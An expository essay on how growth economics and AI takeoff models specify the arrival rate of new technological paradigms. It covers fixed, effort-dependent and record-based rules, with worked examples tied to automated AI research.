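# How new technological paradigms arrive in growth and AI takeoff models: fixed rates, research effort and exhaustion

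## Paradigms, arrival rates and automated research

Growth economists and AI forecasters both build mathematical models of how technology improves. Most of the improvement in these models is gradual, as researchers make existing methods a little better each year. In some models, a new basic approach can also appear at an uncertain date and allow gains that the old approach could not. Modellers disagree about what rule should determine when the new approach appears.

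The disagreement matters more now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If they come to multiply the research done each year by thirty, the mean wait for the next basic breakthrough could be anywhere from ten years (no change) to four months, depending on the arrival rule.

Thirty is a round number and not an extreme one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an automated workforce one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task of up to eight hours. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems match human experts and cost no more to run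 than present ones. Automation has not gone that far. At Anthropic, AI systems completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

### Paradigms and their ceilings

A paradigm is a basic technical approach within which people make many smaller improvements until its possibilities run low. The term comes from Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Economists had tended to explain technical change either by market demand, which determined which of the available options were adopted, or by developments in technology itself, leaving out economic activity. Dosi argued that technical and economic forces act together. The dispute matters for how fast paradigms arrive, because money and people cannot hurry a breakthrough that depends only on the internal course of science.

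The ceiling of a paradigm is the most that improvements within it can achieve. In early atmospheric steam engines such as Thomas Newcomen's, steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston into the near-vacuum that remained. Builders could bore truer cylinders and fit better valves, but no refinement could push a piston of a given size with more than atmospheric pressure, about 15 pounds per square inch. *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies* (Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli, 2014) recounts how James Watt kept the piston and cylinder but used steam for the power stroke and condensed it in a separate vessel. Later builders raised the steam to pressures far above atmospheric, so it could push the piston much harder than air could.

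The steam engine is also a standard example of a general purpose technology, an idea that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. Such a technology has three marks. It spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions among the people who use it. Steam power went from mines to mills, engineers improved it for more than a century, and it made railways and iron steamships possible. (The usual abbreviation, GPT, also names a family of AI models, so the term appears in full throughout.)

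A paradigm can be much narrower than this. The transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, is a paradigm within AI. Chan and colleagues also count "novel paradigms in AI" among the software advances that automated research might produce, and cite recent methods for training language models to reason. Growth economists mostly model the arrival of general purpose technologies, while AI forecasters ask about paradigms within one field. Both can use the same arithmetic, but they may need different rates, because a rate fitted to the two dozen general purpose technologies since farming began is a weak guide to how often machine learning researchers find a new method.

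### Arrival at random

Nobody can predict the date of a breakthrough, so modellers usually treat it as random and specify only how likely an arrival is at each moment. The arrival rate, or hazard, h, is the chance per unit of time that the next paradigm appears, given that it has not yet appeared. Over a short period, the chance of an arrival is approximately h times the length of the period. If h is 0.1 per year, the chance of an arrival in a single day is about 0.00027.

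For longer stretches, one multiplies the chances that nothing happens. Cut ten years into ten slices with a one-in-ten chance of an arrival in each, and the chance of ten empty slices is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.349. Monthly slices give 0.366. As the slices shrink, the figure settles at exp(−1), which is 0.368. In general the chance of no arrival for t years is exp(−ht), so the chance of an arrival within t years is

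1 − exp(−ht)

With h = 0.1 this comes to 39% within five years, 63% within ten and 86% within twenty. The mean wait is 1/h, or ten years. The median wait, which half of all waits exceed, is 0.69/h, or 6.9 years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The mean is higher than the median because a few waits are very long, with one in twenty lasting more than thirty years.

Mathematicians call this pattern a Poisson process. When h is fixed, the process is memoryless, meaning that the time already waited doesn't change the chance of an arrival. *Poisson Processes* (2004), a set of lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, has an example with the same rate. The chance of five years without an arrival is 0.607, and after five such years, the chance of another five is still 0.607.

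Few waits in ordinary life are like that. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a chapter of a course text, compares three kinds of bus service. If a bus comes every sixteen minutes without fail, a passenger who has waited fifteen knows that it will arrive within the minute. If buses often break down, a wait of fifteen minutes suggests that the rest of the wait will be long. Only a memoryless bus leaves the passenger exactly where he or she started. For research, a fixed h therefore means that thirty barren years are no sign that a breakthrough is due, and no sign that the field is dead either. (An observer who did not know h would still learn something from thirty barren years, namely that h is probably low.)

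### Random does not mean exogenous

The arrival rate h can also change from year to year. The chance of an arrival within t years is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the total of h over those years (the integral of h, if it varies continuously). If h is 0.1 for five years and 0.3 for the next five, H is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the chance of an arrival within the decade is 86%, the same as for twenty years at 0.1. As MIT OpenCourseWare explains, a Poisson process with a varying rate is equivalent to one with a constant rate on an uneven time scale. Here, each of the later years counts as three of the earlier ones.

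Whether a paradigm's arrival is random is separate from whether it is exogenous, meaning that nothing inside the model can change the rate. If a modeller sets the next paradigm to arrive in 2040, its arrival is exogenous but not random. If it arrives when total research to date passes some threshold, its arrival is neither random nor exogenous. A Poisson process with a fixed h is both random and exogenous. If h rises with the number of researchers, arrival is still random, but research now hastens it. Saying only that breakthroughs follow a Poisson process therefore leaves open whether more research would bring them forward.

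Probability texts usually write λ (lambda) for the arrival rate, but growth economists use it for something else. From here on, h is always an arrival rate and λ is always the exponent in the Jones equation below. Formulas from other works have their letters changed to match.

### Smooth progress and the returns parameter

Within a paradigm, modellers mostly leave chance out. Their usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, here in the form that appears in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

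dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software it often means efficiency, the useful work a system gets out of a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) measures fishing out, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find once the easy ones are found. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once A has doubled.

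For A to keep growing at a steady rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each 1% of growth in technology requires β/λ percent more researchers. The inverse, r = λ/β, is the returns parameter. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole. At that value, the number of researchers has to grow about three times as fast as technology.

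Automation changes where L comes from. Once AI systems do all the research, the labour available is the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the systems use it, so that L = CA. Better software then amounts to more researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is to say if r is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come faster in proportion. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and below 1 it fades. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 on either definition, but the values differ elsewhere: with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the returns parameter is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.)

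Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

The central estimates of r behind this are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, and a λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with the stepping-on-toes effect, which should keep λ at 1 or less. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains credited to research may be due to hardware, which would make r too high. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make r too low. Epoch AI had better data for the chess engine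 Stockfish, whose developers record the tests they run and the gain from each change, and found an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The evidence is therefore consistent with r being above or below the threshold of 1.

The most uncertain link between better models and faster research, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is how much an increase in the models' capabilities raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Software does not have to provide all of the feedback. In the model used in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere are together enough for growth to become explosive within six years.

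Taken literally, an equation with r above 1 implies that A becomes infinite at a finite date. With Chan and colleagues' figures, that date is about 19 months after the start, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and suggests that the equation may fit well until A nears some upper limit, after which A would level off. Chan and colleagues also accept that r must eventually drop below 1.

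The ceiling of the current paradigm is one such limit, and it might not be far off. On these figures, a tenfold speed-up requires A to rise about 360-fold. If the ceiling is only fifty times the present level, then even if the equation held up to that point, AI systems would reach it in about fifteen months, with progress less than five times as fast as at the start. Further progress would then depend on the next paradigm arriving.

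### Rules for the next arrival

How long that wait lasts depends on what affects h. The simplest rule keeps h fixed. In their survey of growth models built around general purpose technologies, Schaefer and colleagues find this rule in the work of Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey, where the expected interval between two technologies stays the same even with thirty times as many researchers.

Under effort-dependent arrival, h rises with research effort, S, the amount of research done per year (the Jones equation's L, when all of it counts). A convenient form is

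h = h₀ (S/S₀)^θ

where h₀ and S₀ are the starting values. The exponent θ (theta) is the effort elasticity, the percentage rise in the arrival rate from one percent more research. At θ = 0 the formula gives back the fixed rate. At θ = 1 the arrival rate is proportional to research, as in Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's growth model of 1992.

State-dependent arrival ties h to the condition of the old paradigm. The rate might climb as A nears its ceiling, because researchers who run out of improvements start to look elsewhere, or because the mature technology supplies the parts for its successor. In Schaefer and colleagues' own model, the chance of a new general purpose technology rises with the stock of applied knowledge built up under earlier ones. Under such a rule, research affects h only through what it has accumulated, which modellers often track with K, the total research effort so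 far. A thirtyfold jump in research multiplies S by thirty at once, but if K starts at thirty years' worth of research at the old pace, it takes a year to double.

None of the estimates of r settles which rule is right. The returns parameter r describes how improvements within a paradigm contribute to further improvements, while θ describes whether research brings the next paradigm closer, so a field could have a high r and a θ of zero. Historical data also mix the two effects, because if a new paradigm arrived during the years an estimate covers, the fitted curve includes the jump it caused as if it were ordinary, steady progress.

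## Paradigms that arrive at a fixed rate

When economists began building growth models around general purpose technologies in the 1990s, they in effect set the effort elasticity θ at zero. In these models, more research could improve a technology that had already appeared or speed up its spread, but could not make the next one arrive sooner.

### Components before output

Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg set the pattern with *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998, first circulated as a working paper in 1994). In their model, a new technology is better than the old one, but firms can't use it profitably until it has complementary components, as computers need software. Components made for the old technology do not work with the new one.

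The new technology appears at a date the modellers fix in advance. Firms keep using the old technology at first because the new one has no components yet. But anyone who develops a component for it can expect profits later, so workers leave production for research. Output falls because fewer people are making goods and their methods have not improved. Once the new technology has enough components to be the cheaper way to produce, firms switch to it. Further components then raise productivity, and output grows until another technology appears and the cycle repeats.

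Some invented numbers may help. Suppose 100 workers each make one unit of output a year, using a technology with 40 components. The new technology is twice as productive for a given number of components, so it needs only 20 to match the old one. Twenty workers move to research and develop two components a year between them. Output drops to 80 and stays there for ten years. Then firms switch, each year's two new components add 8 units to annual output, and output is back at 100 two and a half years later. (In the model itself, wages and expected profits determine how many workers move.)

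Research in the model affects only the components. With 40 researchers, the slump would last five years, and with thirty times the original number, most of them presumably AI systems, it would last four months. The next technology would still arrive on the same date, because its arrival is exogenous and not random.

Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, points out that if the population grows, the cycles in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model get steadily shorter and disappear in the long run. A sudden supply of automated researchers would have much the same effect, but all at once. The economy would absorb each new technology almost as soon as it appeared, and would then have nothing new to absorb until the next one arrived.

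In a follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg let industries adopt a technology one after another, and each adoption sets off a small cycle. Their example is the transistor, which hearing aid makers adopted first, followed by the radio and computer industries, and later by car makers and telecommunications firms. This makes the spread of a technology more realistic, but new technologies still arrive at a fixed rate.

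### Templates and S-curves

In Helpman and Trajtenberg's original model, output falls as soon as the new technology arrives, but historical technologies often took decades to have any visible effect on the economy. *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change* (Aghion and Howitt 2000, first published in 1998) accounts for this delay by adding a stage.

After a general purpose technology is discovered, each sector of the economy has to find a template, a way of using the technology that the sector can build its own research on. It moves workers from production into research only after it has found one, and it adopts the technology when that research succeeds. Schaefer and colleagues explain that the people who design templates are specialists with no other use in the economy, so their work doesn't reduce measured output. Little seems to happen for a long time, but then many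 sectors find templates within a few years of each other. They all move workers into research, and productivity growth slows while adoption speeds up. The share of sectors using the technology follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Later economists have described this model's arrival rule in conflicting ways. Petsas writes that Aghion and Howitt "endogenized" the arrival times of successive technologies, which would mean that the model itself determines them. Harada (2009), in *The division of labor in innovation*, says that new technologies arrive by a Poisson process whose properties are fixed outside the model. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, also count exogenous arrival among the main assumptions of the early models, including this one.

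The disagreement seems to be about which date counts as the arrival. A sector cannot use the technology until its own research succeeds, so research affects when the technology comes into use. Harada accepts this too, and calls the arrival times "partially endogenized". But the discovery that starts the process arrives at a fixed rate, unlike in Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model.

Petsas's own model leaves less to research than either of these. A single new technology arrives unexpectedly, and industries adopt it at a rate that is also exogenous. If F is the fraction of industries that have adopted it and b is the rate of spread, then

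dF/dt = b F (1 − F)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for the spread of an infection. Adoption is slow at first because there are few adopters to spread the technology, and slow at the end because few industries are left to adopt it. With b at 0.2 per year, adoption takes twelve years to go from 1% of industries to 10%, and another twenty-two to reach 90%.

Research in Petsas's model improves existing products. Firms in each industry compete to develop the next, better version of a product, and their successes follow a Poisson process whose rate rises with the amount of research they do. Researchers are more productive in industries that have adopted the new technology. The large breakthrough, however, arrives exogenously, so more research speeds up small improvements but does not bring the next paradigm sooner.

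### Bigger breakthroughs on the same schedule

These models mostly follow the economy through the life of one technology. Carlaw and Lipsey's 2006 model includes a sequence of technologies because they wanted to explain growth over centuries. It has three sectors. Pure research adds to a stock of knowledge, applied research turns the current general purpose technology into usable methods, and a third sector makes consumer goods. Occasionally, a random event produces a new general purpose technology that embodies all the pure knowledge accumulated by then. That knowledge sets the technology's potential efficiency, and its actual efficiency rises towards that level along an S-curve.

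Schaefer and colleagues note that the size of each breakthrough depends on the stock of knowledge at the time, so more pure research leads to bigger breakthroughs, though it does not make them happen sooner.

The 2011 version is harder to classify because Bekar and colleagues, two of whom built the model, say that its technologies are "developed through endogenous R&D", but in the equations their arrival does not depend on research effort. The model has several general purpose technologies at once, grouped into classes such as power sources, materials and transport. Each class has a laboratory, and the model draws a random number for it in each period. If the number is above a fixed threshold, a new technology appears. Neither the laboratory's resources nor its stock of knowledge affects the draw. Carlaw and Lipsey chose the threshold so that each class gets a new technology every 35 years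 on average, or about one every twelve years across the three classes.

Research determines how good the new technology can become. The knowledge a laboratory produces each year is proportional to its resources raised to the power 0.3. If its resources rose thirtyfold and nothing else changed, it would produce 2.8 times as much knowledge a year, but the average wait for a new technology would still be 35 years.

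Too little research can still delay an arrival. Applied researchers adopt a new technology only if they expect it to be at least as productive as the one they already use. If none of them want it, it goes back to the laboratory for more work. In one set of simulations, the government moved all its research funding from pure to applied research. Incomes rose faster for about fifty periods than they did with the funding split evenly, then fell behind, and growth eventually stopped. Funding does not affect how often the random draws succeed, so lucky draws would have continued, but the laboratories had no new knowledge to put into a technology.

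This test is also part of a dispute about whether the model explains where general purpose technologies come from. The economists Uwe Cantner and Simone Vannuccini argued that Carlaw and Lipsey had gone back to random arrival, with every new technology known from the start to be a general purpose one. Bekar and colleagues reply that the technologies arriving at random are only candidates, which fail if nobody adopts them. That is a fair answer about which technologies succeed, but it means accepting that candidates arrive at a rate that research cannot change.

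### Why modellers fixed the date

Most of these economists were not trying to explain when breakthroughs happen. In the 1980s, computers spread through American offices while productivity growth stayed low, a puzzle known as the Solow paradox. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that electricity had been just as slow to pay off. Steam-powered factories arranged their machines around a central drive shaft, with those that needed the most power closest to it. Electric motors let each machine have its own drive, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, but rebuilding factories this way took decades.

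The early models expressed that story mathematically. According to Bekar and colleagues, their builders designed them to produce a slowdown followed by a surge. For this purpose, a model has to start with a new technology, but why the technology appeared when it did matters little. A fixed arrival date or rate keeps the equations manageable.

The success of such a model is therefore no evidence for its arrival rule. A perfect match to the productivity figures after 1970 would support the idea that components take time and workers to develop, but the same slump would follow if a larger research effort had produced the computer twenty years earlier. The match is also uneven. Bekar and colleagues find no clear slowdown and surge after railways, iron steamships or lasers, and suggest that lasers spread without this pattern because they fitted easily into the existing economic structure.

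Economists who work on general purpose technologies acknowledge that their models don't explain when these technologies arrive. Korzinov and Savin (2016), in *Pervasive Enough?*, complain that the models take the introduction of a general purpose technology for granted, and so obscure whatever influences it. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb write in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that economic models provide little insight into when the next big idea will come along. A fixed h is a reasonable way to represent ignorance about timing, but it assumes much more than ignorance, because it implies that no amount of extra research would change the timing.

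### The case for accident

Someone could still defend that assumption as a claim about the world, since some discoveries are accidents. Korzinov and Savin mention penicillin, which Alexander Fleming found by chance, as a very valuable discovery that took little effort. In their model, the difficulty of a discovery is unrelated to its value, and the people looking for it do not know the difficulty beforehand.

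Other breakthroughs begin in fields that seem unrelated to them. When Columbus crossed the Atlantic, his navigators found that the angle between their compass needles and true north kept changing. This became a serious problem for ocean shipping and drew attention to magnetism. In 1600 William Gilbert proposed that the earth itself was a giant magnet, and the science that grew from this work eventually led to the practical dynamo of 1867. A ruler in 1500 who wanted a new source of power would have been unlikely to think of funding better compasses.

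People may also fail to recognise a general purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues say that inventors built computers and the internet for specific uses, and that their spread to the whole economy came as a surprise. Effort aimed at a promising candidate can also fail. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the features of a general purpose technology, but engineers have not managed to make them efficient enough for general use. If nobody can tell which line of work will lead to the next paradigm, hiring more people to look for it may achieve nothing.

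I think this last step is where the argument goes wrong, or rather where it needs a premise that the examples do not supply.

Fleming's lucky contamination happened in a laboratory culture, and it would probably have come sooner if more bacteriologists had been growing more cultures. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, each with a one in 10,000 chance per year of stumbling on the next paradigm. Then the arrival rate h is 0.1 per year, and the mean wait is ten years. With 30,000 researchers, h is 3 and the mean wait is four months. If discovery is pure luck and each researcher's chance is independent, h is proportional to the number of researchers, so the effort elasticity is 1.

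The compass is a better example for the defence, because the puzzle came from sailors, and more students of electricity would not have led to more Atlantic voyages. Likewise, an AI company that automates its own research does not thereby speed up discoveries in other fields. But h would stay roughly constant only if nearly all breakthroughs came from outside discoveries. If half come from outside and half from the field's own researchers, a thirtyfold increase in those researchers raises h from 0.1 to 1.55, and the mean wait falls from ten years to about eight months. Even if nine in ten come from outside, the wait falls to about two and a half years. For h to less than double, the field's own researchers would have to account for fewer than one breakthrough in 29.

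These figures assume that each additional researcher has separate accidents. Researchers who run nearly identical experiments will share most of their accidents, so h would rise less than in proportion to the number of researchers. It would stay fixed only if the new researchers tried nothing their colleagues had not already tried, or if every breakthrough had to wait for something outside the field.

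## Paradigms that arrive faster when more research is done

Before general purpose technologies entered growth models, Aghion and Howitt (1989) gave each researcher a separate chance of success, which made the arrival rate of innovations proportional to the amount of labour in research. Their working paper, *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction*, preceded their 1992 article and drew on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that fundamental breakthroughs drive capitalist growth and that the hope of monopoly profits drives the research behind them. Proportional arrival is the standard assumption of models in this tradition, which economists call Schumpeterian.

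### The arrival rate and the size of the step

People in Aghion and Howitt's model work either in manufacturing or in research. With S researchers, innovations arrive at the rate

h = aS

where a is each researcher's chance of success per year. One firm's successes are independent of another's. Past research has no effect either, so the process is memoryless.

Each innovation cuts the cost of producing consumer goods by the same proportion. Let γ (gamma) be the new cost divided by the old one. The same inputs then produce 1/γ times as much, which adds ln(1/γ) to the logarithm of output. The expected number of innovations in t years is ht, so expected growth per year is the arrival rate times the size of the step:

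h × ln(1/γ) = aS × ln(1/γ)

Suppose there are 2,000 researchers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success per year. Then h is 0.2, or one innovation every five years on average. If each innovation cuts costs by a tenth, ln(1/γ) is 0.105 and growth averages 2.1% a year. Output is flat in most years and jumps by 11% when an innovation arrives. With 4,000 researchers, the jumps are the same size but come twice as often, and growth averages 4.2%.

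Aghion and Howitt meant the rule that innovations arrive faster when more research is done to cover breakthroughs. Their examples of innovations are the steam engine, the airplane and the computer, although they add that an innovation could be just a new generation of similar goods. They also objected to models in which technology shocks come from outside the economy. In the later models of general purpose technologies, including their own, research speeds up only the small improvements.

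The number of researchers depends on what a success is worth. An innovator earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation, so if the interest rate is i and innovations arrive at a rate of h per year, a patent is worth 1/(i + h) years of profits. With i at 5% and h at 0.1, that is 6.7 years of profits. With h at 3, it is about four months. People who expect a lot of research soon therefore have less reason to do research now. Aghion and Howitt describe an extreme case, the "no-growth trap", in which everyone expects so much research after the next innovation that nobody pays for the research needed to produce that innovation, and growth stops.

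Cheap automated research would weaken this effect. In the example, the value of a patent falls by a factor of twenty when h rises from 0.1 to 3, but research is still profitable if AI systems do thirty times as much of it for the same money.

### The effort elasticity

Proportional arrival means an effort elasticity θ of 1. With S measured relative to its starting level, the general rule is simply

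h = h₀ S^θ

Suppose h₀ is 0.1, so the mean wait is ten years, and research effort quadruples. If θ is 0, the arrival rate and the mean wait stay the same. If θ is 0.5, the arrival rate doubles and the mean wait falls to five years. If θ is 1, the arrival rate quadruples and the mean wait falls to two and a half years.

When researchers repeat each other's work, θ is below 1. If it is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the effective research effort. θ could be above 1 for a while if projects need a minimum number of people to have any chance of working. In the Jones equation, λ describes the same kind of overlap among people making ordinary improvements. The two exponents need not be equal, because a thousand engineers can divide up the tuning of an existing design more easily than a search whose goal nobody can specify.

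To use the rule, a modeler must also decide whose work to include in S. Most researchers in most fields are improving the current paradigm, and their work should not count if it has no chance of producing the next one.

### Cores and peripherals

Van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg (2003), in *How to Sow and Reap as You Go*, separate basic research from applied research. Basic research produces the core of a possible general purpose technology, and applied research adds peripherals, each of which makes the whole technology more productive. Successes in both kinds of research arrive by Poisson processes.

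A core's profitability, its room for expansion and the ease of doing applied research on it are all random, so a core can fail, and successful paradigms arrive less often than cores do. When a good core appears, researchers leave basic research to work on peripherals, which delays the next core. Each further peripheral is less profitable than the one before, so researchers gradually return to basic research. In periods when no good core arrives, applied researchers expand the existing technologies in turn, a process van Zon and colleagues compare to a race.

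The expected interval between technologies in this model must depend on basic research, because otherwise a shift of researchers into applied work could not postpone the next core. Schaefer and colleagues describe the interval as fixed, which is wrong as a description of the arrival rule, but they may have been looking for a long-run trend. The total amount of research in the model is fixed and only its division changes, so the expected interval varies from year to year without shrinking over the centuries.

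Van Zon and Kronenberg's *General Purpose Technologies and Energy Policy* uses a later version of the model, in which some general purpose technologies run on carbon fuels and others do not. Current basic research still determines the chance that a new technology arrives, and a carbon tax makes it more attractive to develop the non-carbon ones. If arrival depends on effort, a government can influence which paradigm comes next as well as when it comes.

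### General innovations and who pays for them

In Harada's model, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics*, doubling the labour in research doubles the chance that a new technology arrives. This holds for both general purpose technologies and special purpose technologies, which are useful in only one industry.

The economy in the model goes through three stages. At first each industry develops its own technology. Then specialist firms appear that develop technology jointly with a customer in one industry and sell the results to other industries, as American machine tool makers did. Finally the specialist firms do the research alone. Joint research raises productivity at once, because industries share their discoveries, but it can slow growth afterwards, because the partners split the profit from each innovation and so do less research. In the simplest version, with a single industry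 and improvements of about a fifth per generation, innovations arrive roughly half as often as before. Growth picks up again in the third stage. Harada uses this pattern to explain why computers did little for American productivity until the 1990s.

How firms earn money from a breakthrough matters even more in Comin and Mulani's *A Theory of Growth and Volatility at the Aggregate and Firm level* (2005). They distinguish patentable new products from general innovations, which are easy to copy and useful to many firms. Their examples of general innovations include mass production, the credit card and the programming language Fortran. The category is wider than that of general purpose technologies because a general innovation does not have to be revolutionary.

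For new products, the arrival rate is proportional to the share of national output that firms spend on them. Comin and Mulani cite firm-level evidence for this from the economist Zvi Griliches. For general innovations they use a different rule,

h = −f + b s^ρ

where s is the share of output spent on the search, f and b are constants, and ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1. If the formula gives a negative number, h is zero.

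Because of the constant f, no paradigms arrive unless research spending exceeds a threshold. With f = 0.1, b = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and s measured relative to its starting level, the arrival rate starts at 0.1. Cutting spending to a quarter reduces the rate to zero, while quadrupling spending raises it to 0.3. The effort elasticity is 1 at the starting level, higher below it, and falls towards 0.5 as spending grows. An economist who estimated θ in a small field just above the threshold would therefore overestimate the effect of a very large increase in research.

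Because s is a share of output, the arrival rate would stay the same if research and output both grew thirtyfold. Comin and Mulani do not defend this feature as a claim about breakthroughs. It would make little sense for the search for a new AI method, since a larger economy doesn't obviously make such a method harder to find.

More research can even delay general innovations. A firm that develops one cannot charge the others that copy it, so its reward is the gain in its own productivity, which is largest for a big and secure market leader. When competitors spend more on new products, they are more likely to displace the leader, which then has less to gain from a general innovation and spends less on finding one. Comin and Mulani use this to explain why research and development spending rose in the postwar United States without any clear effect on productivity growth. With plausible parameter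 values, their model also accounts for about three quarters of the rise in individual firms' volatility and half of the decline in the whole economy's. These results support the idea that one kind of research can crowd out another, but they are much weaker evidence about the value of ρ.

### How researchers divide their time

In the simplest account, researchers go where the pay is better. De Vaal, Yetkiner and van Zon (2002), in *The cyclical advancement of drastic technologies*, use the microprocessor as their example of a basic technology, with hardware and software as the products built around it. As the profits from further products fall close to zero, looking for another basic technology pays better, so researchers switch. Once they find one, they return to applied work and the cycle starts again.

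For example, suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. Improving the current paradigm earns $200,000 per researcher per year at first, and this halves with every 10,000 researcher-years of work. A researcher who looks for a new paradigm instead has a one in 10,000 chance per year of finding one worth $500 million, which is $50,000 a year on average. Everyone works on improvements for the first twenty years, so h is zero. After that, improvements earn less than searching, so everyone searches and h rises to 0.1. The next paradigm arrives on average ten years later, thirty years after the last one.

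Doubling the number of researchers to 2,000 shortens both parts of the cycle and halves its total length. The researchers use up the good improvements in ten years, and the search for a new paradigm then takes five years on average. But someone who observed only the first ten years would see twice as many researchers and no breakthroughs, and might conclude that the extra effort makes no difference.

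The switch could be more gradual. In *Research and Development in the Growth Process*, skilled workers move between research on new product lines and development of existing ones until the two pay equally well, so both continue. A company with automated researchers would face the same choice. If improving existing models were still profitable, most of the additional researchers would do that, and effort towards the next paradigm could rise by much less than thirtyfold, at least at first.

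### When only a record counts

Proportional arrival fits the historical data poorly. If innovations are always the same size, six times as many researchers should produce six times the growth. Kortum (1997) reports in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that research employment in the United States rose sixfold over about four decades, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

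An earlier version, Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), has more of the evidence. The number of patents that France, Germany, Britain and the United States granted to their own residents each year showed no trend between 1952 and 1990, but Japan's did. The model explains these figures without assuming that firms patented a smaller fraction of their inventions. Kortum had concluded in previous work that such a decline was part of the explanation, but surveys of research managers did not support it.

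Researchers in this model have ideas at a steady rate, and each idea is a random draw from a pool of possible techniques. An idea earns a patent only if it is a record, meaning that it is better than every earlier idea for the same product. The first idea is always a record. The second has a one in two chance of being one, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance, because each of the thousand ideas is equally likely to be the best. This holds for any distribution of quality, provided that the draws are independent and come from the same pool. On average, a thousand ideas produce only about 7.5 records, most of them early.

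The same reasoning gives an arrival rule for paradigms, if a paradigm is a project that beats everything tried before it. Let K be the number of projects so far and S the number per year. The next project has a chance of about 1/K of being a record, and there are S of them a year, so

h = S/K

Since S is also the amount by which K grows each year, h is the growth rate of cumulative effort. (Tom Davidson's AI forecasts, which can count trials in researcher-years, use similar arithmetic.)

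There is a neat way to calculate the chance of an arrival over a longer period. If K rises from K₀ to K₁, no record has occurred only if the best of all K₁ projects is one of the first K₀, and the chance of that is K₀/K₁. The chance of at least one breakthrough is therefore

1 − K₀/K₁

The chance that a breakthrough has arrived reaches 50% when a field doubles the total research it has ever done, whether that takes thirty years or one. If the amount of research per year never changes, K keeps rising and h keeps falling. A breakthrough is still certain to come eventually, but the mean wait is infinite because very long waits remain too likely for the average to be finite.

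If research S has grown at a steady rate g for a long time, breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate. Total research so far, K, settles at S/g, so h = S/K = g. At 10% growth, for example, K is ten times the current year's research, and breakthroughs arrive exactly as they would at a fixed rate of 0.1 per year, with a mean wait of ten years. There are more projects each year, but the next success has to beat a higher standard of quality, and the two effects cancel out. Kortum uses this to explain why the number of patents stayed flat while the research workforce grew.

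The two rules give different results when research suddenly jumps. K doesn't jump with S, so a thirtyfold increase in research immediately raises h thirtyfold, from 0.1 to 3. After a year at the new level, K has quadrupled and h has fallen to 0.75. If research goes on growing at 10% a year from its new level, h eventually returns to 0.1. The effort elasticity is therefore 1 on the day of the jump and zero in the long run. In data from forty years of steady growth, θ could appear to be zero even in a field where a sudden jump in research would have a large effect.

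A field's past growth determines how large K is when research effort jumps. If research has grown at 20% a year, K equals only five years of current effort. The arrival rate starts higher, at 0.2, but a thirtyfold increase in effort doubles K in two months, so the burst of breakthroughs is more intense and fades sooner.

### From patents to paradigms

Most records in Kortum's model are small improvements. Kortum shows that productivity can grow steadily while patenting stays flat only if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which the average percentage improvement of a record over the previous best stays constant. Econometric estimates usually put the parameter that sets this average below 0.1. At 0.1, a typical record is about 10% better than the technique it replaces, and only one record in 1,024 is at least twice as good. Records that large would arrive at a rate of S/(1,024K),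 or about one every 10,000 years if research grows 10% a year.

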